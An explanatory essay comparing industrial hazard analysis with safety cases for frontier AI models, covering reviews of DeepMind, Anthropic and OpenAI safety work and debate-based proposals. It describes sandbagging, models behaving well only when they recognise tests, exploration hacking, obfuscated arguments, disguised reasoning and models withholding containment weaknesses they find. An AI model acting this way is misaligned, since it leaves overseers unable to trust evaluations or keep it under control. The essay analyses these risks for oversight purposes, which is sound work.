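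Suppose a hazard missing from the analysis would kill five people once in 1,000 years, at a depot with 20 years left to run. The expected loss is 0.1 lives, so preventing it is worth up to £600,000. If there is a 1% chance that the first analyst hid such a hazard, and the second team would find it 85% of the time, the full study is worth only about £5,000 as protection against deceit, and few companies would pay £100,000 for that.

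Including honest omissions changes the result. If the first team has overlooked one hazard of this size in good faith, and the second team has an even chance of finding it, the second study is worth £300,000, less the cost of fixing the hazard. A duty holder can therefore justify the study without suspecting anyone. The same study also protects against deceit at almost no extra cost, but only if the second team works without the first team's draft and gets its own information about the plant.

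The weighted sample is even better value. If the overlooked hazard is in one of the ten most dangerous nodes, redoing seven of those and three others costs £10,000 and has a 35% chance of finding it. That chance is worth about £210,000. The full study is more likely to find the hazard but costs ten times as much.

An AI model costs very little to run, but checking its suggestions takes time. If it lists 183 entries and an engineer spends five minutes on each, the work takes about two days. That is reasonable for a list that may contain a few hazards nobody else thought of, if the engineers have already written their own list. If there is money for only one more person, that person should study the most dangerous nodes, using the drawings and visiting the tank, and should open the draft last.

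## Safety cases for AI systems that supply their own evidence

A second study of the petrol tank works because the tank is the same whoever examines it, which may not be true of an AI model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, have begun to write safety cases for them. Much of the evidence comes from the model being assessed: its behaviour in tests, what it writes about its own reasoning, and sometimes checks that it runs for the developer.

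### Tests that a model can recognise

An overfill trip cannot distinguish a real overfill from a test in which a technician raises petrol to its sensor. A language model may recognise a test from its text, which might name a company that does not exist or leave a password in an oddly convenient place. The model might then behave better than usual, or do badly on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Neither requires an elaborate plan, since training could have rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

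Suppose an unsafe model does something seriously wrong in one real task in 100 but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that 300 tests show nothing wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Half | 22% |
| 90% | 74% |
| All | 100% |

A safe model would always pass, so if the unsafe model recognises no tests, a clean record is about 20 times as likely from the safe model. If the unsafe model recognises 90% of the tests, that ratio falls to 1.35. Running 3,000 tests would make up for that, but if the model recognises every test, running more would add no evidence. The developer also has to find out how many tests the model recognises without relying on the model's own answer.

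METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions, meaning actions against its developer's intentions, was very low but not negligible. But it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. METR was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Real use is valuable evidence because it isn't a test, but it arrives only after release, just as a depot relying on such evidence would learn whether its trip worked only when a tank overfilled.

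The model's explanations are also evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can expose a false report. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, for example, an agent noted that it had found no dose and then reported one. But METR also recommended investigating more deeply the misaligned reasoning that a model disguises. Written reasoning may also be getting less useful as evidence. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, mentions that the reasoning of the company's Astra-class models has become harder to monitor.

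Some claims in an AI safety case do not depend on the model's behaviour. If a developer writes that a data centre has no outside connection, an inspector can trace the cables, much as a technician can test a plant's safety trip. A reviewer should separate these claims from those the model could influence before deciding how much weight to give tests that found no problems.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

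In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of that safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used the Assurance 2.0 framework, which includes a search for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail.

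DeepMind's argument has two branches. The first is that a model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what it is and what circumstances it is running in. The second uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both branches hold, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have caused severe harm. The second branch is fairly robust on paper, because it would hold even if either the stealth tests or the awareness tests were wrong.

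The reviewers gave counter-examples to the first branch. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. But in July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both companies, people with access to an important system caused the damage without any stealth because the ordinary checks failed.

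DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half of that, which makes it a weaker example than it looks. CrowdStrike alone refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Accidents are less clear as evidence about sabotage, because companies install huge numbers of updates and a few disastrous ones get through by chance, whereas a saboteur has to get a particular one through. However, a model that writes thousands of changes a day would have many chances to try, and a failed attempt might be mistaken for an ordinary bug.

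The problem of recognisable tests is acute in the second branch. A model without situational awareness will fail a test of it, but so might a model that is aware enough to see what the test is for and has a reason to hide that awareness. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. A developer could strengthen the evidence by testing a series of models from weak to strong. The weakest are unlikely to be able to fake failure, so a sudden fall in scores partway up the series would be suspicious.

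Much of what a reviewer would expect to receive with the tank's safety case was missing.

| For the tank | For Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| A drawing of the equipment | No statement of whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards |
| A description of who fills the tank and who supervises | "Internal deployment", which might mean a few researchers or a company of about 185,000 people |
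| A target frequency for accidents | No definition of severe harm |
| A HAZOP and a hazard log | No published hazard or risk analysis |
| A date for the next review | No statement of what behaviour would make the case invalid |

The reviewers saw only what DeepMind had published, so some of these documents may exist. The lack of an expiry condition matters more for a model than for a tank. The argument was sound because the model lacked certain abilities, and DeepMind was working to improve some of them because customers want models that understand their situation.

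Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to work out their own risk pathways, the routes by which a model could cause harm, and compare them with the developer's. They found some pathways that DeepMind's two abilities would not cover. For example, staff might rely so heavily on one model that their safety checks decay, and a later model might then exploit the gaps. An unreliable model could also cause severe harm without being misaligned. The advice resembles the case for having a second HAZOP team do its own analysis before reading the draft. The reviewers did not follow that order strictly, because each read DeepMind's argument before the group drew up its pathways.

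DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the main text of the review does not set out a reply. DeepMind's best defence may be in its original paper, which listed some defeaters of its own case and argued that the case would hold for the near future anyway. The reviewers wanted to know how large those remaining risks were and why they were acceptable. They praised the paper for being unusually explicit, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, which would make the missing hazard log much easier to excuse.

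Robin Bloomfield, who co-created Assurance 2.0, helped design the review, so it is not an independent test of that framework. Its more practical lesson may be about delay, since it is dated April 2026, ten months after the official model description it examined. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents, instead of spending weeks reconstructing them.

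### The form without the hazard analysis

AI researchers borrowed the safety case from older industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) keeps nearly the same definition but applies it to deploying an AI system instead of operating a plant. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers often borrowed little more than the definition. All three work at York, and Habli was among those who defended safety cases against Leveson's criticism, so the objection comes from people who want the method to succeed.

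Engineers at a plant analyse the hazards and remove or reduce them before arguing that the plant is safe. Feakins and colleagues say that AI developers tend to test a finished model and then argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. They also found a published template that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The Military Aviation Authority complained of the same fault in British aircraft safety cases.

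The definition of a hazard is another weak point. Some AI safety cases cover only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides. An analyst could use such a threshold to leave something out of the analysis, much as an analyst can divide gas pipes into sections too small to count.

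One proposal is to borrow the British test of whether risk has been reduced as low as is reasonably practicable, but the test is hard to apply to the largest risks. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. At the offshore industry's £6 million per life, that would justify spending £48 billion on prevention. If the analyst put the chance at one in a billion, it would justify only £48 million. No test of a model could distinguish between those two probabilities, so the analyst would in effect choose the budget.

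Perhaps the best reply comes from OpenAI. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult to reach because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A HAZOP team can ask what "more level" would do because engineers know what a tank is for and how petrol behaves, but nobody can divide a large neural network into nodes and state the design intent of each. Developers have to learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on frontier models.

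The difficulty is a better excuse for a rough estimate of likelihood than for a missing description of the system. DeepMind could have said which staff could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with which tools, without any new science. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, because they call for safety documentation before frontier training continues, not just before release.

The critics' own remedy has a gap when the model may be adversarial. As an example of reducing risk, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. These rates were measured in tests, and they could have fallen by the same amount if the training had mainly taught the models to recognise the tests. A hazard log would record the risk as reduced, but a reviewer would still have to ask what evidence supported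 that entry.

Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal that AI developers should submit a "risk case" (an argument that the system is dangerous) alongside the safety case. They point out that Haddon-Cave proposed risk cases after Nimrod as a replacement for safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a poor reason to dismiss an opposing document when the safety case's author may be misleading the reader. Barrett and colleagues found some of their most useful objections to DeepMind's argument by writing three short counter-cases against it.

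### Debate between two models

A human reviewer may eventually be unable to judge an AI system's work at all, even if the paperwork is honest. Debate is a proposed remedy in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human decides who is right. Suppose one model, Alice, claims that the tank's trip and alarm share no parts because they have separate sensors, cables and power supplies. Her opponent, Bob, challenges the claim about power. Alice breaks that claim into smaller ones, Bob picks one of those to challenge, and they repeat this until the judge only has to decide whether two wires on a drawing lead to the same fuse box. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step in her argument must be false, and Bob earns a reward for leading the judge to it.

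In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), mostly at Britain's AI Security Institute, work out what a safety case based on this idea would need. Their example is an AI research agent inside an AI company that might sabotage the company's work by reporting false results, which is close to an adversarial hazard analyst. One copy of the system answers staff questions but cannot run code. Another works for, say, 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre.

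The developer would have to defend four claims.

| Claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play | A debater avoids a winning argument so that training does not reinforce it |
| At that level of play, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases | A dishonest debater can win with an argument nobody can refute, or the human judges reward wrong answers |
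| The fraction stays small during use, because training continues | The questions change faster than the training can follow |
| Errors at that rate cannot do unacceptable harm | A single wrong answer is enough to cause a disaster |

The failure in the first row is called exploration hacking. If both debaters preferred that nobody discovered the shared fuse box, Bob might never mention it, and training can't reward an argument he never makes. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that this isn't happening. They call such evidence an exploration guarantee, and they say nobody yet knows how to get a robust one. One of their ideas is to train Bob further while Alice stays the same. If he doesn't start winning much more often, he probably wasn't missing arguments that would have beaten her.

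The fourth claim limits where debate could be used. With a perfect training objective, continued training can keep the total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, within a bound of this form:

*loss ≤ constant × ρ × k × √T*

Here *ρ* is the largest loss that any single decision can cause, *k* is the delay before retraining, and *T* is the total number of decisions. Making a hundred times as many decisions raises the bound only tenfold, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls. But the bound is proportional to *ρ*, which is enormous if one decision can blow up a depot. A guarantee that 99% of rows are correct would still allow four false rows in a 400-row HAZOP, and a deceptive analyst needs only one. The sketch is therefore much better suited to research questions, where a few wrong answers waste some time, than to decisions about the tank.

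### Long arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate works only if Bob can find the false step. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with any realistic amount of computing. For example, Alice might use a 1,000-step calculation, in which every step looks fine, to argue that a vapour cloud cannot reach the road. Bob has good reason to think the conclusion is false, perhaps because a similar cloud reached a road elsewhere, but he cannot say which step is wrong. If he has to guess, he will almost certainly pick a sound step, and the judge will side with Alice. Under the usual rules, a dishonest debater can at least force a draw this way. Debate experiments with people have run into the same problem.

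Buhl and colleagues base their sketch on a newer set of rules, called prover-estimator debate, in which Bob does not have to name the flaw. Alice, the prover, supplies the smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. This could help because small doubts about many steps can add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. In a simplified case where the steps are independent and Bob gives each of the 1,000 a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

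If each step in the same calculation were instead 99.99% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct would be 90%. The verdict on the cloud would then depend on a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point per step, which no judge could assess. The new rules therefore require what Buhl and colleagues call stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities do not change the answer much. The debate returns no answer to questions that fail this condition. That is safer than a false answer, but it would be of little use to a depot if all its difficult questions failed.

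When Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025, experiments on debate had given mixed results. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but this benefit had not carried over to cases where the judge knew as much, or nearly as much, as they did. Debate might therefore help with hazard analysis, where two models could have read ten years of maintenance records that the human reviewer will never read. Both models would still depend on those records being true. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch, though they are hopeful about improving the techniques.

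### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI's September guidelines describe a process with some protection against a misleading author. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a safety case for a training run should cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. A different staff member then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The senior leaders who review the case include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof logs and enough access for auditors to check whether the case is valid.

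OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends this beyond training. It requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

The dissent report makes Haddon-Cave's "Mr Awkward" an official role, and QinetiQ might have read BAE's reports if it had been obliged to write one. It works only if its author can safely be awkward. Korbak and colleagues write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak, and one of the three, Jasmine Wang, had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI said the three were dismissed for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Even if OpenAI is right, someone asked to write a dissent report may wonder what information it is safe to include.

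OpenAI also invited six evaluators from Apollo to spend four months at the company, about six times the effort that went into the DeepMind review. But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, evaluators cannot find a problem in a part of the training they never see, even with 24 person-months of work.

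Anthropic publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases, and METR has reviewed several. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), appeared with reviews by Anthropic's own staff and by METR. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on a report about AI systems that speed up AI research, METR criticised Anthropic's reliance on staff surveys, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It also said that Anthropic's argument did not account for a large speed-up before AI could do all of the research.

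Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report show how much a review depends on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report, so the reviewers were like an assessor who can read a tank's safety case but cannot visit the tank. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing.

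METR also received a great deal of private data for the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

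That may well be a good reason, and METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and to publish its main conclusions. But the company decides what evidence the public can see, and the public must trust METR's judgement about the rest. It also matters who orders a review. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review but had not done so for the August report. In offshore terms, Anthropic is a duty holder that has chosen a capable verifier and kept control of its reports.

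### Models that help with their own safety case

It is less clear how much of these documents models write or review. 卜 mentions agents that find and repair faulty training environments, in which a model could score well by cheating, but does not mention models drafting the safety case. Barrett and colleagues state that any use of generative AI in their paper followed ethical guidelines and that they take responsibility for all of it, but they do not say whether or where they used any. Britain's nuclear regulator expects more than that from a safety case, and a review of a safety case could reasonably meet the same standard.

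Models already supply some of the evidence about their own containment. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them, which makes sense because they may find weaknesses that people would miss. If a model reports a way out, engineers can confirm and close it without having to trust the model. If the model reports finding nothing, the barrier may be sound, the model may have searched badly, or it may have withheld what it found.

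OpenAI could measure how well the model searches by planting weaknesses, as a duty holder might plant errors in a worksheet. A model that reports 18 of 20 planted weaknesses can clearly find them, but it could still recognise which ones were planted, report those and leave out a real one. People, or a model from another supplier, should therefore search the same barrier without seeing the first model's report. Any serious weakness that only they find deserves an explanation.
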